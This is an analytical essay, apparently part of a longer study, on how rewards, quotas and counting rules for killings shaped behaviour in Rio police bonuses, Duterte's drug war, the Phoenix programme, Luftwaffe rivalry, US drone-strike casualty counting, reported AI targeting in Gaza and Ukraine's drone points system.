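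At first, killings by police did not count towards the ceiling for deaths. An area's officers could kill more suspects and still collect the bonus, and might even have hoped that the killings would reduce murders by gangs. A later decree added police killings to the total, so a raid that killed five people used up five deaths from an area's ceiling of, for example, 60. Misse dates this change to January 2011, while *Impactos das políticas de segurança sobre os indicadores de criminalidade* (Nicolay, Junqueira and Silva, 2017) dates it to 2010.

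| Year | Killed by police | Murders by others | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,330 | 6,133 | No targets |
| 2009 | 1,048 | 5,793 | Target system begins |
| 2010 | 855 | 4,767 | First full year |
| 2011 | 523 | 4,279 | Police killings count, by Misse's date |
| 2013 | 416 | 4,745 | Top bonus reaches 13,500 reais |
| 2015 | 645 | 4,200 | Payments fall behind |
| 2017 | 1,127 | 5,346 | No payments |

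Murders and police killings both fell by about 18 percent from 2009 to 2010. The next year, murders fell by 10 percent and police killings by 39 percent. If Misse's date is right, police killings fell much faster than murders just when they began to cost officers money. The earlier date fits this drop less well.

Two explanations other than the targets are possible. First, violence was already declining. Police killings fell by a fifth between 2007 and 2009, before the first bonus. Second, the state changed how it policed favelas, the poor neighbourhoods where gangs often held territory. At the end of 2008 it began stationing permanent Pacifying Police Units in some of them, eventually creating 38 units staffed with newly trained officers.

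Stanford's *CDDRL researchers study how to reduce deadly police force* reports an estimate that police killings in favelas would have been 60 percent higher without these units. *Segurança Pública no Rio de Janeiro*, a study of murders from 2003 to 2014, compared places with and without the units and also found that they reduced crime. Nicolay and colleagues used monthly figures for the whole state and instead associated the units with more murders and police killings, and the target system with fewer of both. But their measure of the target system changes for the whole state at once, so it also picks up anything else that changed around that time. The studies that compare places are better evidence about the units, and they make it unlikely that the targets alone explain the fall in killings.

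The strongest test of the bonus, in *Incentive-Based Compensation in Police Forces* (Cabral et al., 2026), compares areas that were all under the target system. Some areas exceed a crime ceiling well before the six months end, so their officers can no longer earn the bonus. The study compares crime in these areas with crime in areas where officers can still earn it, within the same half-year. All three targeted crimes fell significantly where the bonus was still available, and the effect was strongest near the end of the period, when each additional crime was most likely to decide whether officers earned it.

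Steiw (2026), in *Pesquisadores do Insper avaliam a eficácia do bônus financeiro para policiais*, adds that police killings also fell, as did cargo and home robberies, which had no targets. So officers do not seem to have met their targets by neglecting other crimes or shooting more suspects.

The comparison may make the bonus look more effective than it was, because an area usually loses its chance of a bonus after a few unusually violent months, and the violence might have continued whatever the officers did. The effect was stronger near the deadline, which is some reassurance, since gangs have no obvious reason to time their violence around police bonuses. But officers may also have manipulated the figures as the deadline approached. The study found signs that they reclassified street robberies as thefts in the last two months, much as New York commanders had downgraded larcenies, although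 it concludes that this did not undo the overall benefit.

Deaths are harder to reclassify, but a person whose body is never found may be recorded as missing. Reports of missing people rose from 4,631 in 2007 to 5,975 in 2012, while murders and police killings together fell by 2,963. Even if every additional missing person had been killed, that would account for less than half of the fall. They probably account for far less, because studies that Misse cites found that most missing people return home and that no more than 14 percent might be dead. If 14 percent of the additional missing people had died, that would explain about 190 deaths.

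The figures are also less reliable because militias, the armed groups that control parts of the city and often include police, hide the bodies of people they kill. In early 2016 the only area to win an award was Jacarepaguá, where militias had expanded the most. A low count there could have resulted from good policing or from militias hiding bodies.

Police killings began to rise again in 2014, when the bonuses were at their most generous and before the payments ended, so ending them cannot have started the increase. The size of the bonus may have mattered less by then because few officers could expect to receive it. Only three areas won awards in the first half of 2014, compared with more than twenty in the first half of 2011. The new units in the favelas were also losing control to gangs. Killings kept rising after a fiscal crisis stopped the payments, and reached a record 1,814 in 2019.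 Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As opções político-institucionais que reforçam a continuidade do Estado de Coisas Inconstitucional* (2024) attributes the earlier fall to the targets and the units together, and the end of the rise to a 2020 Supreme Court case on police operations in favelas. Police killings had fallen to 871 by 2023.

### The 2025 revival

In September 2025 Rio's state assembly voted to bring back a bonus of 10 to 150 percent of salary, this time for civil police officers who seized heavy weapons or "neutralised criminals". Human Rights Watch's *Brazil* (2025) reports that Alexandre Knoploch, one of the legislators who introduced it, explained that "neutralise" meant "kill". Federal prosecutors asked the governor, Cláudio Castro, to veto it. Their main concern was the payment for neutralising people (Procuradoria Federal dos Direitos do Cidadão, 2025).

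Castro vetoed the bonus in October on constitutional and budgetary grounds. Malay Mail (2025) noted that police had killed about 700 people in the state in 2024, 86 percent of them black. Vieira (2025) reported in *Com déficit de R$ 19 bi, Estado aposta em renegociação* that the assembly overrode the veto on 18 December.

The left-wing party PSOL then asked the Supreme Court to strike down the bonus. PSOL (2026) argued that the court had already ruled that police may use lethal force only as a last resort. By mid-2026 Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who is in charge of the case, had asked the state for information but had not suspended the bonus. RioOnWatch, which campaigns on behalf of favela residents, says that officers are still rewarded for killing but gives no payment figures.

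The state also still uses the target system. An October 2025 guide (Governo do Estado do Rio de Janeiro, 2025) gives an example in which violent deaths must fall by 6 percent in six months, from 2,394 to 2,250. Police killings count as violent deaths, so an officer who kills a suspect could qualify for a personal bonus while making it harder for the whole area to meet its target.

### Payments per killing in the Philippines

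The Rio bonus also rewarded arrests and rescues, but testimony from the Philippines describes a much narrower reward scheme. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to kill drug criminals, and by the government's own count police killed more than 6,000 people in anti-drug operations during his term.

*"If you are poor you are killed"* (Amnesty International, 2017) quotes an officer from an anti-drugs unit in Metro Manila, who said that police headquarters secretly paid his unit 8,000 to 15,000 pesos (then about US$160 to $300) for each person killed and nothing for arrests. Two hired gunmen separately told Amnesty that a police officer paid them to kill drug users and dealers, and paid more for dealers.

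These accounts were anonymous, but a former insider later gave a similar one under her own name. In October 2024 Royina Garma, a retired police colonel who had been close to Duterte, told a House of Representatives committee that the national campaign had copied a system from Davao, the city where he had long been mayor. She said the system paid officers 20,000 to 1 million pesos for killing a suspect, depending on the target. Garma had a possible motive to cooperate, since she was accused of ordering a murder, which she denied. Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's first national police chief, and Bong Go, his longtime aide, both denied that a reward system had existed.

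The testimony is good evidence that some officers received money for killings, but weaker evidence of how many did. It also cannot show how many victims would have lived without the payments. Duterte had publicly encouraged the killings and promised to protect the police who carried them out, which might have been enough to motivate many officers.

Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 on an International Criminal Court warrant, and the government sent him to The Hague. Prosecutors there accuse him of murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity, which he denies. In February 2026 the judges held hearings on whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

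### The price of an arrest

We can think of an officer who confronts a suspect as comparing two rewards, r_K for a killing and r_A for an arrest. Let d be the value in pesos that he puts on all his other reasons not to kill, including his conscience and the risk of prison, minus the value he puts on avoiding the danger and paperwork of an arrest. He gains by killing if r_K − r_A is greater than d. If a killing pays 15,000 pesos and an arrest pays nothing, an officer whose d is 10,000 pesos will prefer to kill.

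The choice depends on the difference between the rewards, so also paying 15,000 pesos for an arrest would remove this officer's reason to kill. Ukraine goes further by rewarding captures more than kills. Officers respond to the rewards they actually expect, which in Colombia often differed from the written ones.

Rio's target system made r_K negative, by an amount that depended on the area's count. Suppose each officer loses 4,500 reais if the area exceeds its ceiling. Early in the period, one more death might raise the chance of that by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 90 reais per officer. If the area is already at its ceiling, one more death costs each officer the full 4,500, and any deaths after that cost nothing. Because every officer in the area loses the money, colleagues have a reason to restrain a violent officer, or to help him hide a body.

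The value of d can also change, because it depends on whether anyone can contradict the officer. A suspect who survives can tell a judge that he was unarmed, but if he dies, the officer who shot him often writes the only account of the threat. In Rio, that account was the basis for recording a killing as "resistance", and in the Philippines, police reports routinely stated that the suspect had fought back. Duterte told a Senate hearing in October 2024 that he had instructed officers to encourage suspects to fight so that the officers could kill them. An investigator who has only the officer's report cannot tell a provoked or invented gunfight from a real one. Cano's count of entry wounds was valuable because it did not depend on what the officers had written.

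## What do quotas and rivalry do to the choice of targets?

The police in Rio and Manila decided whether to shoot suspects they had already found. Rewards can also distort the earlier choice of whom to look for. In South Vietnam, the Phoenix programme had monthly quotas for catching or killing the civilians who ran the insurgency.

### The Phoenix quotas

The programme began in 1968 and targeted the "Viet Cong infrastructure", the people who collected taxes, recruited, spread propaganda and governed villages for the insurgents. District offices pooled reports from the army, the police and the militias, and kept lists of suspects. An office recorded a suspect as "neutralised" if someone killed him, captured him or persuaded him to defect.

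Officially, killing was the last resort. A CIA document ranked it below capture, open defection and, best of all, a suspect who secretly changed sides and stayed in his post. Prisoners could identify other members, and *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) quotes an American adviser as saying, "You can't get information out of a dead man." But the quotas covered neutralisations of every kind, so a dead suspect counted as much as a prisoner. In 1969 the goal was 1,800 a month. According to CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'*, the total had reached 12,156 by August, or 84 percent of the required 14,400.

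Most of the forces that filled the quotas did not work for Phoenix. *How 'Free' Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) cites Thomas Thayer, a Defense Department analyst during the war, who found that forces assigned directly to Phoenix accounted for only 2 percent of neutralisations over a year and a half. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) examines the programme's computer file, which covers July 1970 to December 1972, and finds that the Special Police and two militias, one guarding villages and the other roads, carried out about two-thirds of the killings and captures.

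Of the 49,756 people the file lists as neutralised, 45 percent had been captured, 31 percent (15,438 people) had died and 24 percent had defected. Phoenix was therefore not mainly an assassination programme. Police in towns mostly made arrests, while the militias, which worked in more contested areas, killed more often. The quota gave equal credit for an arrest and a killing, so local conditions probably decided which happened.

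A district office could also get credit without choosing a target. Only about a third of the killings and captures came from operations that targeted a specific person, and nearly half of the dead and captured had not been on any list. A militia might ambush a group on a path at night, and the office could then identify one of the dead as a tax collector. In about a third of all neutralisations, an agent or informer made the identification. Citizendium's *Phoenix Program* states that the quotas encouraged people to denounce others over private grudges. This is plausible because an office short of its quota has little reason to ask why an informer offered a name, but it is hard to say how often it happened.

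In February 1969 the programme adopted stricter definitions of what counted as a neutralisation. CIA's *Can We 'Neutralize' the VCI?* reports that officials at district level or above made up about 13 percent of the people neutralised in 1968, 21 percent in 1969 and 24 percent in 1970. These officials were only about 10 percent of the infrastructure, so the programme was not just catching the lowest-ranking people.

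But the rise does not prove that anyone had begun to pursue more senior targets. If an office neutralises 100 people, of whom 13 are senior, and a new rule excludes 38 of the junior ones from the count, the senior share rises to 21 percent (13 of 62) even though the office's targets are the same. In its comments, the CIA also defended going after junior members, arguing that recruits become harder to find as the risk of capture rises, so the Viet Cong might eventually find it easier to replace leaders than followers.

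### Did Phoenix catch the wrong people?

Officials with a quota have a reason to take whoever is easiest to catch, and innocent people may be the easiest because they do not hide. Kalyvas and Kocher quote a Greek villager's account of a German raid that caught only men with no ties to the partisans, because the men with ties used to sleep outside the village.

Kalyvas and Kocher believed the Phoenix file showed the same pattern on a large scale. The file marked suspects as "confirmed" if three independent sources or one irrefutable source had identified them. From January 1971, government forces killed or captured about 6 percent of confirmed suspects and 53 percent of unconfirmed ones. Kalyvas and Kocher concluded that real agents usually escaped while innocent people did not, and estimated that Phoenix killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for each Viet Cong agent.

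Douglass showed that this comparison rests on an error in the data. Phoenix staff used one worksheet for suspects still at large and another for people they recorded only after a death, capture or defection. Only the first worksheet had a field for confirmation. A later conversion of the file to a modern format turned the missing answers into "No", so all 48,074 people from the second worksheet appeared unconfirmed.

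About 6.6 percent of the suspects from the first worksheet later died, defected or were captured. Kalyvas and Kocher's figures give 6.1 percent for the confirmed suspects (492 of 8,079). Confirmed suspects therefore seem to have fared about the same as other suspects on file, and the estimate of 38 to one has no support. But the correction does not show that Phoenix mostly caught the right people, because the file records whom the offices called Viet Cong, and there is no independent list to compare it with.

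The studies also do not show how much the quotas affected any of this, because they do not compare districts with high and low quotas. People do not even agree on whether the programme worked. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) notes that its modern advocates call it devastatingly effective, while critics call it a merciless assassination campaign.

### Rivalry among fighter pilots

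A fighter pilot usually knows which planes are the enemy's, so his choice of target depends more on how much danger he will accept for another victory. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) studied 5,081 German fighter pilots of the Second World War who had each claimed at least one enemy plane. To verify claims, the German air force required a witness for each one and routinely investigated crash sites on German territory. One of the pilots, Heinz Knoke, received credit for 33 planes but not for another 19 he claimed.

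The pilots followed each other's scores closely. During the Battle of Britain, Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had almost the same number of victories when Mölders had to go to Berlin for three days of meetings. He agreed to go only if Galland could not fly on those days either. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, accepted and grounded Galland, one of his best pilots, for the three days.

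The study measures the effect of such rivalry using the German armed forces' daily bulletin, which occasionally praised a pilot by name. Only 60 fighter pilots ever received this honour. The study looks at pilots who had once flown in the same squadron as the honoured man but no longer served with him. They were often hundreds of miles away, so good weather or weak opponents at his base would not explain a change in their results.

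These former colleagues normally shot down 0.7 planes a month and had a 2.7 percent monthly risk of dying. In the month of the mention, they shot down 1.4 planes and their risk rose to more than 4.1 percent. Other pilots had similar recent records but were never mentioned in the bulletin. Their former colleagues did not react, which suggests that public praise made the difference, rather than a colleague's success alone.

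The effect depended on the pilot's skill. The table uses the matched sample to compare pilots who had the best previous records with everyone else. "Loss" means a pilot disappeared from the records for good, usually because he had died.

| | Top 20% of pilots | Bottom 80% of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Average victories a month | 2.41 | 0.50 |
| Additional victories a month after a mention | 1.01 | 0.23 |
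| Increase in the monthly risk of loss | 82%, not statistically significant | 164% |

Both groups raised their scores by a little under half, but the weaker pilots took much greater risks to do it. A rough calculation from the study's average rates suggests that, in an average month, 100 of the weaker pilots would shoot down about 50 planes and lose one man. After a mention, they would shoot down 23 more planes and lose 1.6 more men, or about 14 additional planes for each additional loss. For the best pilots, the same calculation gives about 100 additional planes for each additional loss, although the increase in their losses may be due to chance.

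Flight logs survive for 14 of the former colleagues. Combat missions made up 50 to 60 percent of their flights before a mention and more than 75 percent just after it. In the larger sample, losses per day with a victory also rose, so pilots were probably taking more risks in each fight as well as fighting more often. For example, a pilot could attack from a poor position, go after a second plane when he was exhausted, or keep fighting in a damaged aircraft.

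Ager and colleagues think the motive was mainly personal. Pilots reacted more strongly if they came from the same part of Germany as the honoured man. They did not react more strongly if they had more former colleagues in common with him, as they might have if they were worried about their reputation among those colleagues. The study cannot establish whether the rivalry hurt the air force overall, which would depend on the cost of training replacements and how good they were.

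Careful verification did not prevent this distortion, because the additional victories were real. Pilots died as a result, and the scores did not count their deaths. The 25th Infantry Division's contest in Vietnam at least deducted points for American deaths.

### Classifying the dead

A crashed plane is good evidence of what a pilot hit, but after a drone strike in a remote area, officials may not know who died. The number of civilian deaths they report then depends on what they assume about the unidentified dead.

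Becker and Shane (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that President Barack Obama had accepted a disputed counting method for US drone strikes. According to several unnamed administration officials, the method in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Airwars adds that the method apparently dated from the previous administration. The method resembles MACV's 1966 rule in Vietnam, which let units report dead men of fighting age as enemy soldiers.

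Under such a rule, the recorded number of civilian deaths depends mostly on how hard officials look for evidence. If m men die, a share f of them are fighters, and officials find proof of innocence for a share p of the others, they will record m(1 − f)p civilian men. Suppose p is 2 percent because investigators can rarely visit the site. If 90 of 100 dead men were fighters, officials will record 0.2 civilians on average. If only 30 were fighters, they will record 1.4. The reported share of fighters falls only from 99.8 to 98.6 percent, even though the strikes are far less accurate.

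ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* connects the method to a June 2011 statement by John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. Some officials objected to the method anonymously. The Intercept (2014) repeats a quote from the Times in which one of them said of the people counting the corpses, "they're not really sure who they are."

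The method could also affect later targeting. Obama wanted to decide personally whether the CIA could strike when it lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die. Officials who see almost no civilian deaths in the records will more easily feel certain that the next strike will kill none. If they also assume beforehand that unknown men near a target are combatants, ten such men will not count against the strike.

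In May 2013 the White House published its standards for such strikes and denied that it treated all men of military age near a target as combatants. The denial does not fully settle the matter, because the method Becker and Shane described already exempted men whom intelligence had cleared. The disagreement is about how much evidence officials needed before they counted a dead man as a civilian, and neither the anonymous accounts nor the denial gives a figure.

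### Producing targets in Gaza

Much of the dispute over Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 has been about how the military chose targets. Most of the claims come from two investigations by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied largely on anonymous intelligence officers. Both investigations describe software that helped produce targets. According to Common Dreams, a system called the Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and one called Lavender marks people.

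The 2023 investigation reported that the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generated targets "almost automatically". The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". One source told +972 that officers had no time to examine each target in depth and felt their superiors judged them by how many they generated.

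For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system that scored people there on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak in the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, along with their homes. One officer said superiors kept shouting for more targets, and on days with too few targets, the officers accepted people with lower scores.

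The same investigation claims that officers were allowed to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one source who said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Such a check might catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas.

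The sources also said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 people would be false alarms. The error rate can also be higher than average among the last targets on a list. If 95 percent of the 10,000 people with the highest scores were militants, an overall accuracy of 90 percent would mean that only about 88 percent of the other 27,000 were. Pressure for more targets therefore tends to add people who are less likely to be militants, much as ICE's additional arrests were mostly of people without convictions.

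The Israeli military denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. In April 2024 it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law. This contradicts the officers' account of 20-second checks, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or the approval records to see who is right.

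Repetition by many news organisations does not make the Lavender claims better established. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so those two prominent reports drew on the same witnesses. But the six officers claimed first-hand experience, and a 2021 book gives their account some support. The book, published under a pen name by someone Abraham identifies as the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200, called for a machine to solve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

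The book shows that a senior officer wanted faster target production, but not that the army rewarded officers for it. The investigations describe pressure from superiors but mention no formal quota or bonus. They also describe a permissive policy on civilian casualties, which could have led to many of the same deaths even if nobody had counted targets.

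## How does Ukraine's points-for-kills system work, and what has it distorted?

Ukraine advertises its rewards openly, whereas evidence of the pressure on Israeli targeting officers comes mostly from anonymous witnesses. The Army of Drones Bonus programme, whose points Ukrainians call e-points, began as a pilot in August 2024 (Shevko, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, 2025) and expanded the next year. By spring 2026, nearly 95 percent of the units that fly drones had joined, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied*, 2026).

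### From a strike to a new drone

In April 2026 a drone crew from the Spartan Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a Russian soldier in a field. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* describes the two videos the brigade submitted. In the first, from the attack drone's camera, the man throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. The second, from a surveillance drone, shows him lying motionless and then zooms in on his face.

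A claim needs at least two videos. An attack drone usually destroys its own camera when it explodes, so its video shows the target but not what the explosion did.

The unit uploads both videos to DELTA, military software that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from the front into a shared picture of the battlefield. Analysts in Kyiv then check the claim on behalf of Brave1, the government's defence technology agency. One team goes through thousands of hits a day, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The analysts decide whether the crew damaged or destroyed the target and award points accordingly. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

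These checks are much stronger than those in Vietnam or Colombia, because someone outside the unit looks at evidence of every strike. But the analysts work for Brave1, which designed the competition and benefits when the programme looks successful. A short video may also leave it unclear whether a man who raises his hands is panicking or trying to surrender.

Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, watched crews' claims go through this process at a drone headquarters near the front. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026) reports on the article he wrote about the visit for the *Heywood Quarterly*. A large screen showed how many Russians the drones had killed that day, week and month, and the total rose by eight in the two hours he was there. Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve, but the game-like treatment of killing made him uncomfortable.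 He objected on moral grounds and did not accuse anyone of inflating the count.

Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a website where they order equipment from manufacturers and review it. The Defence Ministry pays for the orders. By November 2026 the site offered about 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth (Mukhina 2026, *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*). Items in stock arrived in about eight days, but in June 2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commanded a drone company, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting for its drones since January.

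The points buy equipment for the whole unit, whereas a Colombian soldier earned leave or a medal for himself. That probably weakens the temptation to cheat for personal gain. But a unit that runs out of drones is in danger, so its members still have a strong reason to want points.

### What each target is worth

The ministry changes the point values as its priorities change. It now keeps most of them secret, so the figures below come from officials' remarks and press reports.

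| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | An infantryman rises from 2, 3 or 4 points to 6 |
| 2025, probably September | An infantryman rises from 6 points to 12 |
| October 2025 | Units can earn points for deliveries by ground robots |
| March 2026 | Crews earn extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems |
| April 2026 | A drone operator becomes worth twice an infantryman |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone becomes worth five times a piston-engined one |

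Sources disagree about the early point value of killing an infantryman. The BBC says it was originally 2, while Shevko says 3. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who created the programme, says in the magazine profile *WAR GAMES* that it was 4 before the rise to 6. There may have been several small increases, or the sources may be using different categories of target.

The date of the rise to 12 points is also uncertain. Laichter puts the doubling in September 2025, and The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* also reports a rise from 6 to 12. But Shevko mentioned a value of "up to 12 points" in June, and The Star's *Points for the kill* (2025) describes a 19 July strike on two soldiers on a motorcycle as worth up to 24 points. Some kills may have earned 12 points before the general increase, or The Star may have applied the new value to an old strike.

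These increases greatly changed which targets were worth pursuing. At 40 points, a tank was worth 10 to 20 infantrymen at the lowest reported values for infantry. If a tank still earns 40 points, it is now worth just over three infantrymen.

The early point values encouraged crews to hunt expensive vehicles. Shevko reports that some drone teams chased armoured carriers while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close. After a heated discussion between senior commanders and drone unit leaders, the General Staff raised the reward for an infantryman to 6 points. Russia had also pulled its equipment back from the front and was relying more on small infantry groups, Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told the *Washington Post* in a report republished by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

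Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, objected in 2025 that under the new point values an ordinary infantryman could earn a crew 12 points and a skilled Russian drone operator only 3.2. He also thought crews no longer had enough reason to look for the air defences that shot down Ukraine's most expensive drones. By his figures, an operator was worth about a quarter as many points as an infantryman, but since April 2026 an operator has been worth twice as many. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*, the ministry reasoned that killing an operator stops his drones from being launched.

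Other point values encourage crews to save lives. Al-Majdalani notes that moving wounded comrades by ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position. An analyst who checks the videos told the BBC that a capture is worth ten times as much as a kill, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for captured Ukrainians. Attempting a capture therefore earns more points on average than a certain kill if it succeeds more than one time in ten.

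Drones can sometimes take prisoners without any infantry nearby. Beehner and Poltorakov (2026), in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, report that Russian soldiers surrendered their position to drones and ground robots of the 3rd Assault Brigade in June 2025, and call it the first recorded case of its kind. But most crews that see a soldier from the air probably have no safe way to bring him in, so a high point value for captures can change only some of their decisions.

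### Cash for kills and captures

A Ukrainian cabinet resolution of 12 June 2026 added personal payments for soldiers who fight at close range, according to *Украинским военным введут доплаты за уничтоженных и пленных оккупантов*, which cites the Defence Ministry. A soldier who provides video receives 15,000 hryvnias for killing an enemy in a firefight or hand-to-hand combat. Soldiers who take a prisoner share 100,000 hryvnias. The unit's commander approves the payments each month, and soldiers receive them with their regular pay.

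Ukraine's new contracts pay assault infantry a base of 20,000 hryvnias a month, according to the same article, although bonuses can raise the total to 460,000. A capture is therefore worth five months' base pay, and a kill about three weeks'.

A soldier acting alone earns 85,000 hryvnias more for a capture than for a kill. This advantage shrinks as more soldiers share the reward. If seven take part in a capture, each receives about 14,300 hryvnias, slightly less than one of them could have earned by killing the man. A large group might still prefer the capture for other reasons, but splitting the reward weakens a rule that otherwise favours taking prisoners.

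Some drone crews were already earning money. According to ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026), the battalion commander Maksym Bohachuk said in January 2026 that operators regularly received cash for destroyed equipment, but that the payments depended on their unit's command. Russia pays its soldiers too. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025) mentions bonuses of $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank. Beehner and Poltorakov believe that Russia's cash incentives damage discipline, though Poltorakov is a Ukrainian officer and therefore not a neutral observer.

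### Complaints from the front

Ukrainian soldiers mostly complain about how units choose, film and share real strikes. No soldier in these reports describes inventing a kill, possibly because of the video checks.

Many successful attacks earn no points because a crew must submit two videos, one from the attack drone and one from a second drone showing the result. Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, told Shevko that his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three other vehicles. The crew needed both videos to claim them. The attack drone's signal may fail just before impact, or the second drone may be correcting artillery fire. A crew that wants points has to keep a surveillance drone over the target when it could be looking for the next one.

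This rule most disadvantages units that fly missions far behind the Russian lines. Rostyslav, a soldier in the 411th drone regiment, said in 2025 that his unit flew 10 or 15 kilometres into the enemy's rear but could not film the results, so the missions did not count. The programme has since begun to reward reconnaissance, according to *Updated e-Points system* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, but a strike still needs proof. Crews therefore have a reason to choose a soldier in a nearby trench over a more important target that they cannot film.

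Units also argue over who made a kill, since artillery, mortars and several drones may all have fired at the same target. Denys joked that "you can't kill the same Russian five times." A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that others had already disabled. Some of these second strikes make military sense, because Russian crews can tow a damaged vehicle away and repair it. But the points give a unit the same reason to attack a wreck that is beyond repair.

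Competition can also waste drones. *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* describes several teams sending drones after the same two Russian soldiers. If each drone has a 40 percent chance of success, three launched at once have a 78 percent chance of killing the target. Launching them one at a time and stopping after a success gives the same chance but uses only about two drones on average. The race therefore wastes about one drone on average, unless the delay would let the target escape.

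Shevko reports two more serious problems. Some units keep intelligence from their neighbours so they can make the kills themselves. Others move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving the quiet sectors exposed. Neither decision would lower the unit's score. A software developer he quotes asks what happens if a quiet sector comes under attack after its defenders have earned few points and received few drones.

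### Do the rich units get richer?

Units need drones to earn points for more drones. Denys compares the programme to football's Premier League, where a club without money can't catch up. Fedorov called it a "self-reinforcing cycle" in The Guardian, but meant this as praise. The best units also get priority access to new equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026).

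Shevko reports that many units get only about 20 percent of their drones through the programme, which lets us estimate how far this cycle might go. Suppose a unit receives 100 drones a month from other sources, and every 100 drones it flies earn enough points for 20 more. Those 20 earn another four, and so on, until the unit has 125 a month. A poorer unit that starts with 20 ends up with 25. The gap grows from 80 drones to 100, but the richer unit still has five times as many.

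So the cycle has a limit if both units earn the same points per drone. Poorer units probably earn fewer, because they are less likely to have a spare surveillance drone to film the second video. If so, they also fall behind in relative terms.

Giving more equipment to successful units can be the right decision. The Strategist's *Now that's innovation* argues that productive units get more of the equipment they think they need, and that the government and manufacturers learn from their orders what is useful at the front. Some infantry units without a proper drone team have set one up to earn points, which is probably what the government wanted. But a high score may reflect a busy sector as well as a skilled crew. Under Holmström's model, the government would reward units less for results that depend on where they are fighting.

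### How commanders and officials reply

Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames the withheld intelligence and the gaps in quiet sectors on "selfish commanders", who he says are a minority. He gives an example of cooperation in which his regiment and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together. Both units had a claim to the same vehicle, and each commander insisted that the other take the credit because the other's unit needed the drones more.

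Fedorenko may be right about most commanders, but the programme still gave selfish ones more reason to hide information, because a neighbour's kill could now leave them with fewer drones. Even the generous commanders in his story knew that giving up the credit meant giving up equipment.

Other soldiers find the programme useful. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that little else still motivated his exhausted comrades. But another doubted that points could solve the army's deeper motivation problem, and said they would not stop people from fleeing the military. In a June 2026 report that Low (2026) reposted, Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian serviceman, called the equipment a "lifeline". He said crews now pursued targets the General Staff considered important, whereas before they might have hit whatever was available.

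Zhluktenko's account and the earlier complaints can both be true. If the General Staff raises the points for a target, crews will probably look for more of those targets. They will also do less of whatever earns no points, such as sharing information or guarding a quiet sector. Adjusting points is relatively easy when the work appears on video, but it is much harder to decide how many points to award when an attack never came because a sector was well defended.

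### How much difference did the points make?

Ukraine's drones hit far more targets in 2026 than before. The Defence Ministry recorded about 105,800 hits in January and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 2 million. These are verified hits on many kinds of targets, including vehicles, drones and ammunition depots, and a hit does not necessarily destroy the target.

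The number of hits more than doubled, but the reported number of Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded grew much less, if at all. Ukraine's figures were about 35,000 in December 2025 and 35,300 in March 2026. Averre gives more than 320,000 for the year by mid-November, or roughly 30,000 a month. A rising total of hits therefore does not show that Russia is losing more men.

Officials credit the points with some earlier increases in casualties. Fedorov said the kill count doubled in a month after the reward for an infantryman rose from 4 points to 6. The ministry says that later doubling the reward also produced measurable improvements. But a higher reward gives crews more reason to film and report kills they would have made anyway, so some of the increase could come from better records, even if every video is genuine.

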